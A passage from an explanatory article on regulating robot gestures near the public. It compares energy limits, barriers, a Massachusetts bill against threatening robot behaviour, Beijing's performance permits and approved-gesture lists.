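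The bill would barely restrict ordinary expression, since greetings and dances aren't threats. It would limit robots' usefulness mainly by stopping security companies from using them to intimidate people, which is presumably what the sponsors want. According to The Robot Report, the robot maker Boston Dynamics and two industry groups testified in favour of it. But it would not have covered the dance in Cupertino or the kicks at martial-arts shows, where nobody was threatening anyone.

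The available records don't show that the bill has become law. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025) was with the Senate's Ways and Means Committee in December 2025. According to Plural Policy, a site that tracks bills, a new draft, H.4637, replaced the House version in October 2025. If the bill hasn't passed when the two-year session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to file it again.

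### A list of approved gestures

Aviation keeps interceptions manageable with a small set of signals, and robots could have one too. A rule might permit a wave, a nod, a bow and a pointing gesture, each with a set speed and reach, and forbid all of them while the robot is holding a tool. The robot with the knife would have to put it down before turning to answer, or keep chopping and answer by voice.

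None of the rules discussed here goes that far, but Beijing's trial has some of what such a rule would need. Officials review the content of each show beforehand, and one of the three companies has developed more than 20 custom routines for its robots. A reviewer could watch each routine in an empty room, measure how far the limbs reach and decide where the audience has to stand. The permit criteria also include "expression safety", but the reports don't define it, and it may concern what a robot says more than how it moves.

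People judge the purpose of a routine once, when they decide whether it belongs on a list like this. After that, a monitor only has to check that the robot is running an approved routine with an empty gripper. This is easy for a preprogrammed robot. With a vision-language-action model, developers would have to make the model call stored gestures and keep it from improvising others. The robot might still nod by accident, so an energy limit would have to make those movements harmless.

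Limiting a robot to approved gestures makes it less flexible. A stored wave can't adapt to a guest sitting unusually close, and a robot with four gestures will get boring. But guests who meet the same wave in every restaurant will learn what it means and may notice sooner when an arm does something else. An approved gesture can still do harm in the wrong place, as an approved dance would have beside the table in Cupertino.

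### Which restriction catches which movement

The restrictions allow different movements. The table is based on an energy limit that is safe for an empty hand, a barrier that keeps everyone out of reach, and a list of allowed movements that includes high-fives and a stage kick but no gestures with tools.

| Movement | Energy limit permits it | Barrier permits it | Ban on threats permits it | Approved list permits it |
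|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle high-five | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Powerful kick on a stage | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polite turn with a knife in hand | Yes, if slow | Only out of reach | Yes | No |
| Slow raised arm as a bluff at a trespasser | Yes | Only out of reach | No | No |

An energy limit protects poorly against the knife, because a blade can cut at speeds that are harmless for an empty hand. A ban on threats doesn't cover the knife either, because the robot's gesture is polite. The stage kick meets every rule except the energy limit, so it still needs a barrier.

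| Restriction | Who has to judge purpose | Main cost in usefulness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all signalling with strong actuators | Whoever decides which movements are signals | Handshakes, dances, sign language and legible reaching | An argument, not a rule |
| Energy and speed | Nobody | Backflips, hard kicks and lively gestures near people | Standard for industrial robots since 2025, draft for balancing robots in 2025 |
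| Place | Nobody | Physical contact, floor space and staff time | Beijing trial since August 2026 |
| Meaning | A court, afterwards | Intimidation by security robots | Massachusetts bill, no record of enactment |
| Vocabulary | Whoever approves the list | Improvised gestures | Content review in Beijing's trial |

The broad ban is the hardest of these to justify, because it depends on judging the purpose of every movement and gives up signals that make people safer. Limits on energy and place are a better default for robots near the public, because they would also have protected people from the kicks and falls that nobody intended. An organiser can choose the energy limit for a robot that shakes hands or the barrier for one that does backflips. A robot that does both should finish the backflips and switch to the lower energy limit before anyone opens the gate.
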